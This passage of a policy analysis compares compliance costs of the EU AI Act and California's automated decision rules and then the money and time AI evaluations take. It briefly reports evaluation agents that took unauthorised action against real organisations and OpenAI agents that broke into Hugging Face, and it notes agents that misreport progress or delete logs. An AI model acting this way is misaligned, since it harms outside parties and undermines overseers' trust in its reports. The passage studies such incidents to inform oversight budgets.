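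The €400,000 figure is easier to defend, because the study itself adds upfront and yearly costs, giving a first-year range of €264,400 to €401,450 for a 100-person firm with no quality management system. CEPS said that the original numbers were different and that Mueller had probably just added the highest upfront cost to the yearly cost. Mueller's mistake was to treat the top of the study's range as the cost to a typical firm. For a firm with 50 employees, the range is €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if the firm already has a system to upgrade.

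Mueller also calculated that €400,000 would take up about 40% of the profits of a firm with a turnover of €10 million, which implies a profit of about €1 million. Most of the expense is one-off, so in later years the €71,400 would take up about 7% of the same profit, before any spending on new products.

Neither side questioned the unit cost of €29,277, although the experts at the workshop had doubted the wage used to calculate it. Doubling that wage would raise every figure in the table by about 80%, a larger change than the baseline produces.

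### Why the standards mattered

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that, if followed, gives a presumption of compliance. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write the ones for the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks whether each standard accurately reflects the law. If it does, the Commission has it listed in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption applies only after that listing. A maker can comply with the Act without a standard, but it then has to decide for itself how robust its system needs to be, and be ready to defend that decision to a regulator.

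Standards experts told Renda and colleagues, for their 2021 study, that standards work on AI would take several years. Notified bodies with the right skills were in "extremely short supply", and they found it difficult to estimate the price of an assessment before the requirements and testing procedures were defined. Lawmakers nevertheless gave makers of stand-alone systems two years from the day the Act came into force, until 2 August 2026, and makers of regulated products one year more.

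By October 2025 the standards were so late that CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure. National members normally comment on a draft during a stage called the enquiry, then vote formally on the final text. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the two bodies would skip the vote if the enquiry was positive and leave the comments for the next version. This saves time, but a firm that builds its procedures around the first version may soon have to pay to revise them.

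The first standard completed was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Under the original deadline, makers would have had to comply ten weeks before they could rely on even this standard for a presumption of compliance.

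### The proposal for a conditional start

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal to amend the Act published on 19 November 2025, would have made the start of the high-risk duties depend on whether firms had the tools to comply. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the Commission would first confirm that harmonised standards, common specifications (the Commission's own substitutes for standards) or guidelines were available. The duties would begin six months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for regulated products. If the confirmation never came, they would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

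Lawmakers dropped the condition and made the two final dates fixed. Compared with the original deadlines, makers of stand-alone systems gained 16 months and makers of regulated products gained 12. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June, and the Council, which represents the member states, followed on 29 June. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments were published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July.

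In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council emphasise legal certainty and the time firms need to adapt. The conditional version would have provided little of either. Firms could not have known their compliance date in advance, and makers of stand-alone systems would have had only six months to finish preparing after the Commission gave its confirmation. That is a short time for a small firm that has to build a quality management system. The Commission would also have decided whether its own guidelines were good enough for the transition period to begin, and firms that disagreed would have had reason to lobby for a later confirmation.

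The condition might not have brought the duties forward by much. *prEN 18282*, a catalogue entry from iTeh Standards, lists the cybersecurity standard for publication on 12 January 2027. The quality management standard took legal effect about three months after adoption. If the cybersecurity standard takes as long, it will have legal effect in mid-April 2027. If the Commission had waited for it, the duties for stand-alone systems would have started in mid-October at the earliest, about seven weeks before the fixed date. The Commission could have started them much sooner only by relying on guidelines or common specifications.

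Fixed dates bring back the risk that the duties will begin before standards and guidance are ready, which the condition was meant to prevent. The law requires the Commission to have both in place in time, but does not postpone the duties if the Commission fails.

### Changes that lower the cost

The 2026 amendments also made the 2021 cost estimate out of date. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of the law, shows that small and medium-sized firms may now fill in a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies must accept. These firms may also meet parts of the quality management requirement in a simplified way, an option previously limited to the smallest companies. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, restricts this option to firms without partner or linked enterprises.

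Other changes reduce the number of systems covered. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or similar purposes, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. They also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime and into its own safety law, which will get similar AI requirements by August 2028. Manufacturers may therefore save less from this move than it seems, because they will still have to do much of the work.

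### The case against the delay

When the Commission published its proposal, digital rights groups such as European Digital Rights (EDRi) attacked the wider package as a rollback of people's protections. The delay means employers can use hiring systems and banks can use credit-scoring systems for 16 more months without the testing the Act was supposed to guarantee.

Postponing the high-risk requirements will have some effect beyond 2027, because they don't apply to a type of system that is already on the market when they begin. If a firm sells one copy of a recruitment tool to a private employer in November 2027, it can keep selling the same tool afterwards without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. The delay therefore lets more systems qualify for the exemption, and gives makers a reason to release products before the start date and avoid major changes afterwards.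 Many AI products need frequent updates, though, so some exemptions may not last long.

As with medical devices, the extension also favoured firms that had waited. It was published nine days before the original deadline, "at the very last minute" according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. By then, a company that had taken the deadline seriously had paid for most of its preparations.

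The argument for postponement is that firms could not comply efficiently without standards. The European Parliament and Council warned that keeping the original date risked "a significant increase in implementation costs", though they gave no figure. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the delay was meant to give companies access to standards and guidelines before the duties begin. Danish Standards publishes standards, so it has an interest in their use, but the reasoning is sound. Without a common method, each maker would have to design its own tests, and some would have to repeat them once the standards appeared.

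This argument justifies a delay for the duties that lacked standards, but it is weaker for the rest. Lawmakers could have staged the duties and started with quality management, for example a year after its standard took legal effect. That would have brought the quality management duty forward by only about seven weeks, to October 2027, but it would have let firms spread the work. The main drawback is that once the other standards arrived, firms might have had to rewrite the testing and risk management procedures that a quality management system must include.

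### Whether the new dates are realistic

As of late 2026, the quality management standard is in force and others are still in development. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as one of the first in a set of standards that will also cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging. The logging standard was still a draft in July 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026).

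The cybersecurity standard has little room for further delay. If it takes legal effect in mid-April 2027, makers of stand-alone systems will have about seven and a half months to apply it. A delay of about seven weeks would cut that to about six months, the period that the Commission's proposal would have allowed. The draft reached the enquiry stage in May 2026, more than eight months after its due date. Firms can start from the draft, but they risk having to redo some of the work.

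Notified bodies are further behind in some respects, because a national authority must designate each one before it can assess AI systems under the Act. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge that member states were late in setting up both the authorities and the conformity assessment system. Designation under the medical device rules took 842 days on average. At that pace, a body would have had to apply by August 2025 to be ready for biometric systems on 2 December 2027. Bodies that already work under other EU laws can reuse their documents, which should speed up the process.

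Late standards could also increase demand for notified bodies. A maker of a biometric system can choose to do its own assessment if it fully applies the relevant harmonised standards or common specifications. If neither is available, it has to use a notified body.

Lawmakers added an 18-month arrangement for regulated products. During that time, notified bodies already designated under a product law, such as the one on medical devices, can under certain conditions assess the AI in those products without a separate designation under the AI Act. They can apply for that designation at any time, and bodies seeking designation under both laws can submit a single application where the product law allows it.

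Assessors' temporary power lasts 18 months from when the amendments took effect, so it ends in late January 2028, six months before the duties for regulated products begin. A body that applied for designation in July 2026 and waited 842 days would not be designated until November 2028. Medical device assessments often take 13 to 18 months, so one that starts in early 2027 could still be unfinished when the temporary power ends. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by extending the temporary power past August 2028, at least for bodies that have already applied for designation.

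## California's estimates for automated decision rules

California's privacy regulator forecast the cost of its rules on automated decisions, then narrowed the rules and published a new forecast. The ten-year total fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Less than half of the drop came from covering fewer firms, and about a third came from a new assumption about what firms already do.

The rules apply to businesses covered by the state's main privacy law. A business that lets software make significant decisions about people, such as whether to hire or lend to them, must tell them beforehand, explain the decision if they ask and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses must also write a risk assessment before certain uses of personal data, such as selling it. Larger businesses and data brokers (firms that trade in personal data) must have a cybersecurity audit every year. California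 regulates the most capable AI models under separate laws.

### How the economists built the first estimate

California requires a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment for any rule with an economic impact above $50 million in a year. *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) multiplied the number of firms by the hours per firm and the hourly cost.

The economists had to estimate how many businesses the privacy law covers because no database lists them. They calculated from payroll and industry data that 24,667 firms had revenue above the law's threshold of about $28 million. Smaller firms are covered if they buy, sell or share the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn half their revenue from selling or sharing data. The economists counted every smaller firm in industries where this seemed plausible, which added 27,659 firms for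 a total of 52,326. They thought this total was probably too high. Leaving out the smaller firms with fewer than five employees would have reduced it by about 41%.

| Rule | Firms | Hours per firm | Cost per hour | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | 25,167 | 750 to 1,250 | $75 to $290 | $2.05 billion |
| Automated decisions | 13,082 to 52,326 | 240 to 360 | $91.14 | $835 million |
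| Updates to existing privacy rules | up to 52,326 | varies by change | mostly $91.14 | $369 million |
| Risk assessments | 13,082 to 52,326 | 120 | $56.40 | $207 million |

The audit figures came from conversations with industry experts. A firm with revenue below $100 million would do the audit in-house for $56,250, while one above $1 billion would hire a leading auditor for $362,500.

Nobody knew how many firms used automated decision technology, so Behnke and colleagues calculated the cost if 25%, 50% or 100% of covered firms did, and averaged the three results. The average is equivalent to 58% of firms using it, so the published estimate of $835 million is higher than the 50% scenario, which comes to about $715 million. The economists used their own judgment to estimate the hours, assuming that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on the work for 60 working days.

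The 120-hour estimate for a risk assessment covers only organising and recording information, because the economists concluded that existing law already required most of the analysis. They noted that a complete assessment typically takes months and involves several employees. They also priced only one assessment per firm. For all three new duties, they assumed that each later year would cost 15–30% as much as the first.

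These estimates don't give a unit cost for testing an AI system. The draft rules did require testing of technology that identifies or profiles people by physical traits, such as software that infers emotions from faces. Firms would have had to evaluate whether it worked as intended and did not discriminate, or review the supplier's evaluation. The economists included this work in the 240 to 360 hours without estimating its cost separately, and the regulator later deleted the requirement.

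### Why the estimate fell by half

The regulator released a narrower draft in May 2025. Privacy World's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reported a projected first-year saving of about $2.25 billion, or 64%. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* gives the ten-year totals and lists the changes behind them. Applying those changes one at a time to the original inputs gives an approximate breakdown:

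| Reason for the fall | First year | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer firms covered | $0.70 billion (31%) | $2.1 billion (42%) |
| Firms assumed to do more already | $0.53 billion (24%) | $1.6 billion (33%) |
| Less work per firm | $0.45 billion (20%) | $1.2 billion (25%) |
| Audits postponed | $0.54 billion (24%) | close to zero |

The amounts in the second and third rows depend on the order in which the steps are counted. Counting the cut in audit hours first would move about $0.13 billion of the first-year decrease from the second row to the third.

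Nearly all of the first row comes from the automated decision rules. The agency limited them to significant decisions made with technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. It dropped other uses, such as profiling people for advertising. It then estimated that 10% of covered firms, or 5,233, would have to comply, 83% fewer than the earlier average. The agency says it based this estimate on its own "knowledge and expertise". If the true share were 20%, these rules would cost about $0.9 billion over ten years instead of $0.45 billion.

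The second row is a change to the baseline for audits. Industry experts had told Behnke and colleagues that only 10% of firms with revenue below $100 million, and half of those above $1 billion, assessed their security against a recognised framework. The economists assumed that firms that did so would save 30% on an audit. The agency applied that saving to every firm, reasoning that existing law already requires reasonable security and all firms should therefore be using a framework. This follows from the convention of assuming full compliance with existing law, but a firm that has neglected its security will still pay full price for its audit. The change lowered the forecast by $1.6 billion but did not reduce the work firms must do.

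The third row reflects real cuts in the requirements. For instance, auditors no longer have to explain why they consider a security measure irrelevant to a business. Again relying on its own expertise, the agency estimated that audits would take 25% fewer hours and risk assessments 10% fewer. Yet the ten-year cost of risk assessments, $621 million, is close to what the original inputs imply, so some other input, perhaps wages, must have risen.

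CalChamber, the state's largest business lobby, complained that Californians deserved transparency about how the economic analysis was done. This criticism is weak for the first estimate, which details its hours, wages and firm counts, but stronger for the revision, which cut billions of dollars by applying a few unexplained percentages.

By contrast, the forecast of ten-year benefits, which counts only avoided cybercrime, rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though the rules had become narrower and the audits would start later. The forecast period had also moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037. Benefits in the first forecast grew by about 50% a year, so this one-year shift alone could account for nearly all of the increase.

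The California Privacy Protection Agency does not seem to have updated the alternatives it had considered. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, signed in August and September 2025, estimates that the "less stringent" option would cost $7.8 billion, compared with $4.8 billion for the rules the agency adopted.

### The final dates

The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA’s New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. The duties start later, and the audit dates depend on revenue in a particular year, as the law firm Alston & Bird explains:

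| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Automated decision rules | 1 January 2027 |
| Risk assessments for activities already under way | 31 December 2027 |
| First audit, revenue above $100 million in 2026 | 1 April 2028 |
| First audit, revenue of $50 million to $100 million in 2027 | 1 April 2029 |
| First audit, revenue below $50 million in 2028 | 1 April 2030 |

The original draft gave every firm 24 months to complete its first audit. Counting from January 2026, when the rules took effect, the final deadlines give the largest firms three months more than the draft did, the middle group 15 months more and the smallest 27 months more.

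The California Privacy Protection Agency reasoned that firms with higher revenue could more easily bear the cost of complying early, and that smaller firms would benefit from what others had learned and from a larger workforce of auditors. Each audit period ends on 1 January, so the April deadline leaves three months to write the report. For automated decisions, the agency judged that about 12 months after approval was enough time to build or adapt systems for handling requests. Businesses had asked for more time for both audits and automated decisions.

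The auditor workforce matters more than the agency's brief mention suggests. Based on the revised hours, auditing all 25,167 firms in one year would take about 5,400 full-time auditors, while auditing the 6,758 firms with revenue above $100 million would take about 1,800. Staging the deadlines so that these larger firms go first cuts the initial demand by two-thirds, but the cost calculation did not account for whether even 1,800 qualified people would be available.

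Revenue is an imperfect guide to risk, as tonnage was for chemicals under REACH. Behnke and colleagues assumed that the state's 500 registered data brokers all had revenue below $28 million. If so, these brokers, whose main business is personal data, have until 2030 to complete their first audit. IAPP's *CPPA Board tees up new consultation* reports that board member Drew Liebert asked for more economic analysis of a separate audit date for firms with revenue above $1 billion. The final rules do not set one.

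### The federal survey of AI developers

A federal proposal from the same period would have applied to far fewer companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, wanted companies with advanced AI models or large computing clusters to report to it every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days. It estimated that its survey would take a total of 5,000 hours a year and that between zero and 15 companies would have to respond. Rinehart (2025) divides this total among 15 companies to get 333 hours each in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. With five companies, the same total would be 1,000 hours each.

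The bureau did not convert the hours into dollars. Three business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, told it that 5,000 hours was far too low. Peko Wan, the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 per company per year. At 333 hours, even the lower figure would be more than $1,700 an hour, so Wan's estimate must assume much more work, very expensive staff or both.

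The proposal was based on an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule, so there are no actual reporting costs to compare with the estimate.

### Estimates from language models

Rinehart also tested whether language models could estimate compliance hours. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a compliance officer at a company subject to the original California draft or the federal proposal. Each model had to estimate the hours needed to comply in the first year and each year after.

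| Rule and period | Official hours | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, first year | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Risk assessments, later years | 18–36 | 40–150 | 150–240 |
| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Federal survey, first year | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that the official figures may be systematically too low, but the first-year answers give only mixed support for this. ChatGPT's range for automated decisions was mostly below the official one, and its figure for the federal survey was also lower than the official figure. Claude's survey figure was four times ChatGPT's, so the choice of model made a larger difference than the gap between the official figure and that of either of the other two models.

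The models' estimates may also cover more work than the official one. The official 120 hours cover only the work that the new rule adds to existing duties, while Rinehart describes asking for the hours needed to comply. A model that counted the whole task would give a higher number even if the official estimate were right. For a fair comparison, the prompt would have to specify that only the added work counts. Repeated runs would show how much each model's answer varies.

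The results for later years are more useful because all three models' estimates were higher than the official ones for the California rules. The official figures for those years are weak. Behnke and colleagues based the 15–30% share on what firms pay to renew certification under other security frameworks, then used the same share for automated decisions. But firms will have to answer consumer requests every year, and the cost will depend on the number of requests.

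Rinehart's dollar totals are less reliable than the hours because they appear to be ten times too high. He puts the official ten-year cost of risk assessments at $4.4 billion to $7 billion, but the official inputs are $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year, which add up to less than $0.8 billion even before discounting. His totals based on the models' hours also appear ten times too high. If every covered firm complies, the hours estimated by Claude and Grok imply a cost of about $5 billion to $7 billion for risk assessments, not the $47 billion to $74 billion he reports.

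There are no actual costs yet to show whether the officials' or the models' estimates were closer, because the automated decision duties do not begin until January 2027 and the first audits are not due until 2028.

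## What AI evaluations cost in money and time

The Californian and federal estimates relied on assumed hours, but researchers and government testers have measured what some AI evaluations cost. Their figures range from a few cents for one attempt at an easy task to about $400,000 for investigating a single incident. Most of these figures include only what the evaluator paid to use the model, which can be less than a tenth of the full cost.

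### What the money pays for

An evaluator first has to build a test or adapt an existing one. It then pays for the use of the model, usually by the token (a word or part of a word), and for the computers an agent works on. Someone has to grade the results. To judge whether a score is worrying, the evaluator may also need people to attempt the same tasks. All of this takes staff time, and tests of dangerous abilities also need secure networks.

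Grading can cost more than the agent's work. PaperBench is a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and another model grades their attempts against 8,316 criteria. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, puts the cost of the agent's model use at about $8,000. Grading adds $1,320 with a cheap model, or about $16,600 with a stronger one. A reduced version cuts the cost of grading to $10 a paper, but it doesn't run the agents' code, so it can't show whether the code works.

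Automatic grading also leaves work for staff. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that two models can have similar pass rates even though one is more likely to take disruptive actions or misreport its progress. To detect such differences, evaluators have to read the transcripts, which are step-by-step records of what each agent did.

Comparing AI agents with human experts is expensive because the experts have to spend time doing the tasks. RE-Bench, from the evaluation organisation METR, has seven AI research tasks with a limit of eight hours each. Experts made 71 attempts, which is up to 568 hours of work. At $200 an hour, 568 hours would cost about $114,000. The computing for one agent to attempt all seven tasks costs $140 to $840, excluding the cost of using the model.

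Nobody seems to have published a price for secure access, but evaluations clearly need it. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed that agents in a routine hacking evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI tightened the security of its evaluations and said in October that more work remained.

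### The $40,000 leaderboard

The best-documented costs come from the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a public comparison of AI agents. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The agents made 21,730 attempts at tasks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 per attempt.

That average is a poor guide to the cost of any particular evaluation. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, calculated the median and maximum cost of running one agent through a whole benchmark. The Hugging Face article gives the minimum:

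| Benchmark | Tasks | Cheapest run | Median run | Most expensive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | $4 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA (research questions) | 165 | $7.80 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web (using websites) | 300 | $5 | $276 | $1,610 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $2 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | $0.12 | $67 | $625 |
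| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $0.31 | $22 | $180 |

Much of the spread comes from the price of the model. In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. Cost also depends on the scaffold, the software that turns a model into an agent. In a separate $22,000 comparison, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold with the agent's configuration. Higher spending did not reliably produce better results. On GAIA, one agent cost $2,828 to run and got 28.5% of the answers right, while another cost $1,686 and got 57.6%.

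A law on frontier models covers evaluations at the expensive end of this range. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists June 2026 costs for one pass through five software and research benchmarks, which total $5,699 for Claude 5, $3,095 for GPT-5.5 and $2,747 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. By comparison, Ndzomga's median cost for one agent across seven HAL benchmarks is about $800.

The $40,000 does not include the cost of the engineers who built HAL's testing software or the staff who reviewed the results. It does include some money spent on runs that Kapoor and colleagues later had to discard, because they found that one scaffold had leaked benchmark data to the agent.

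Published model costs can be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated HAL's costs from its token records and found that one run listed at $489.29 should have been listed at $41.76. The leaderboard had not properly accounted for the discount that developers give on text a model has recently processed. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses the problem with software that calculates costs from logged model use, so that results stay comparable when prices change. A regulator could ask evaluators for token counts as well as invoices.

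### Repeated runs

HAL's $40,000 generally covered one attempt at each combination of model, scaffold and task. One attempt is weak evidence, because an agent may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. On an earlier customer service benchmark, an agent's score could fall from 60% for a single attempt to 25% if it had to succeed on all eight attempts. Running all of HAL eight times would cost about $320,000.

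The random error in an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts at each task, so spending eight times as much on repeats makes that error only about 2.8 times smaller. Repeats don't reduce the error from having too few tasks. Srinivasan and Menzies compared two agents on 48 software tasks. The better one cost five times as much and scored 14.6 percentage points higher, but they could not rule out chance with so few tasks.

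Detecting rare behaviour takes far more than eight runs. If a model does something dangerous in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs, eight runs give only an 8% chance of seeing it, and a 95% chance takes 299 runs. For behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of runs, a 95% chance takes about 3,000 runs. A rule that fixes the number of repeats also determines which risks the evaluation is likely to miss.

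### A hacking test and an investigation

Individual runs on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, can be cheap. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, the network has no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429. At those prices, all 23 runs would cost about $6,700.

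These figures cover model use only. They leave out the five months that AISI spent designing, building and securing the network with a security company, and the review of the design by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The $429 also excludes runs that did not finish. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a regulator that wanted to know how well they work would need to pay for another test.

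An investigation after an incident can cost far more than a planned test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated the agents' behaviour. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the work used about $400,000 in model credits, which OpenAI provided for free.

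The credits paid for models to read the agents' records, which were too long for people to read in the time available. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. Their time on site was at most 18 person-days. At $200 an hour, that comes to about $29,000, less than a tenth of the cost of the model use.

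METR estimated the $400,000 using OpenAI's list prices, so OpenAI's own cost was probably lower. The estimate excludes OpenAI staff time and any work the investigators could not do. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* noted that the report covered one week of activity and seven agreed questions. The investigators also could not run experiments on the main model.

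OpenAI's credits made the investigation possible but left the investigators dependent on the company they were investigating. A government that wants independent investigations would have to budget for this model use or require developers to provide it.

### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

In a static test, a model answers a fixed list of questions, often thousands of them. Most of these questions add little information. A question that every model gets right, for example, doesn't help rank them. Researchers found that HELM, a large static suite, could use 100 to 200 times less computing and still rank models in nearly the same order. Others cut a test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

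Agent benchmarks usually have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, so fewer can be removed. Each remaining task can take an agent many steps, and the result depends on the scaffold as well as the model. A small set of tasks that gives accurate results for one scaffold may give misleading results for another.

Ndzomga's method keeps only tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved. In a standard model of test questions, a task's information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success. This value is 0.25 for a task with a 50% pass rate and about 0.01 for one with a 99% pass rate, so the first is about 25 times as informative. The method removes 44–70% of tasks, making a benchmark roughly two to three times smaller. The Hugging Face article gives the saving as 2 to 3.5 times.

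This method suits a leaderboard better than a safety evaluation. In Ndzomga's tests, the shortened benchmarks ranked agents well but predicted their actual scores much less reliably when the set of agents changed. A regulator usually needs the actual score, because a ranking doesn't show whether a model crosses a danger threshold. The method also drops the tasks that few earlier agents could do, which are often the ones that would reveal a new dangerous ability.

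EarlyEval saves money within each task by stopping a run once the outcome seems clear. Shi and colleagues trained two small prediction programs on more than 21,000 records of past runs. One estimates the agent's chance of success and the other its chance of failure, and the run stops when either estimate is high enough. In one example, an agent fixed a bug at step 23 and then kept testing until step 45.

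Across three benchmarks, EarlyEval cut the number of steps by 13–26%, and 89–97% of its predictions were correct. If cost is proportional to steps, that makes a test 1.15 to 1.35 times cheaper. If these savings multiplied perfectly with Ndzomga's, agent tests would be about 2 to 4.5 times cheaper, still far from 100 times. EarlyEval also needs records of earlier agents on the same test, which a new safety test does not have. An evaluator who stops a test early will also miss anything the agent does later, such as deleting its logs.

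Another method is to stop repeating a test once the score is precise enough. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a free tool that does this and saved 57–97% of planned runs in trials. Those trials used public benchmarks, mainly static ones such as maths and science questions. The saving depends on how many repeats the evaluator had planned, so a firm that planned only three has little to cut. The tool requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, because even one success may be what a safety test is meant to detect.

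Buyers of agents can save much more because they only need to choose one. Srinivasan and Menzies tested a method that gives every candidate a small trial, drops the worse half and repeats. On the software benchmark, it usually found an agent statistically indistinguishable from the best one the buyer could afford, for 6.6% of the cost of testing every agent on every task. This result relied on the advantage of having each task's cost in advance. A safety evaluator cannot use this method to drop models, since the law may require a result for every one.

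Reusing results may save more than any of these methods. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, because they usually publish a single score and don't release the detailed records. The Hugging Face article recommends publishing the full records in a shared format. Under REACH, companies avoided many animal tests by sharing old studies. But AI results go out of date faster, and they can be reused only if the model version, scaffold and token limit are the same.

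### Cheaper tokens and longer tasks

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year over the past five years. At that rate, a score that costs $1,000 to reach this year would cost about $77 next year.

Evaluators of frontier models cannot count on that saving. Part of it comes from switching to a newer, cheaper model that performs as well as an old one, but a safety evaluator has to test the model a company wants to release. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that some open models matched older closed ones in hacking tests and cost much less to run. Those open models save money for someone who wants that hacking ability, but they do not make the newest closed model cheaper to test.

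Tests also need more tokens as models take on longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. With a low token limit, an agent may fail only because it runs out. An expert would need about 20 hours to break into one of AISI's earlier simulated networks, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

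Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of hacking task that the best models could complete from about two hours to 14 hours. This raises the cost at most 20-fold, since agents that finish early do not use all their tokens. Higher limits do not always help, as every model stopped improving within the usual limit on a set of health questions.

AISI had earlier estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete grew nearly six-fold a year, doubling every 4.7 months. Its data suggest that a task six times longer needs roughly 3.5 to six times as many tokens. If evaluators keep lengthening their tests at that pace, the price per token would have to fall by about 70–80% a year to keep spending on tokens constant.

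The same test gets cheaper to run over time. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for 61% less than GPT-6 Astra. But once models solve a test every time, evaluators have to build a harder one. Cost estimates should therefore separate repeats of old tests, which are likely to get cheaper, from tests of new abilities, which may not.

### How long evaluations take

Running a test now takes much less time than building one:

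| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Setting up an existing benchmark | up to a person-week, or hours with HAL's software |
| Running a benchmark one task at a time | up to several weeks |
| Running it on hundreds of computers at once | hours |
| Building Zero Energy | five months |
| Testing GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | four days |
| METR's work at OpenAI | six days over three visits |
| A full investigation of an incident | weeks or months |

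The last row is METR's own estimate, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI originally planned for METR to spend two days on site, then invited the investigators back twice when the first data proved inadequate. If a deadline had allowed only the original two days, the report would have been weaker.

According to Constantin, AISI spent four days, 10 to 13 November 2026, testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and published the results on 1 December. The median of the 12 runs took 15.4 hours and the fastest took more than five, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in four days. That requires several copies of the network and enough access to the model. If a developer limits how fast outside testers can use its model, a short testing period may not be long enough.

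Building a new test is harder to speed up. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. At the earlier pace, the length of hacking task that models could complete would have roughly doubled in that time. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive as saying the institute expected the network to last much longer. If a law gives testers a week or two before a model's release, they will have to use tests that already exist. Regulators who want new tests have to pay for them before anyone knows which model they will be used on.

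A human study falls between the two. Ten experts could complete the 568 hours of work behind RE-Bench's comparison in about seven working days each. It would probably take longer than that to find ten suitable people, check their backgrounds if the subject is sensitive, and fit the work around their jobs.

### A worked budget

Suppose a law requires an outside evaluator to assess whether one new model could carry out serious cyberattacks. In the low-cost case, the evaluator uses three existing benchmarks and compares the model with published human results. In the high-cost case, the evaluator also builds a new simulated network and runs its own human study. Staff and experts cost $200 an hour in both cases.

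| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or building tests | $24,000 | $664,000 |
| Model use | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Computers and security | $5,000 | $100,000 |
| Grading and reading transcripts | $8,000 | $80,000 |
| Human comparison | $0 | $114,000 |
| Running the tests and writing the report | $32,000 | $192,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $1,210,000 |

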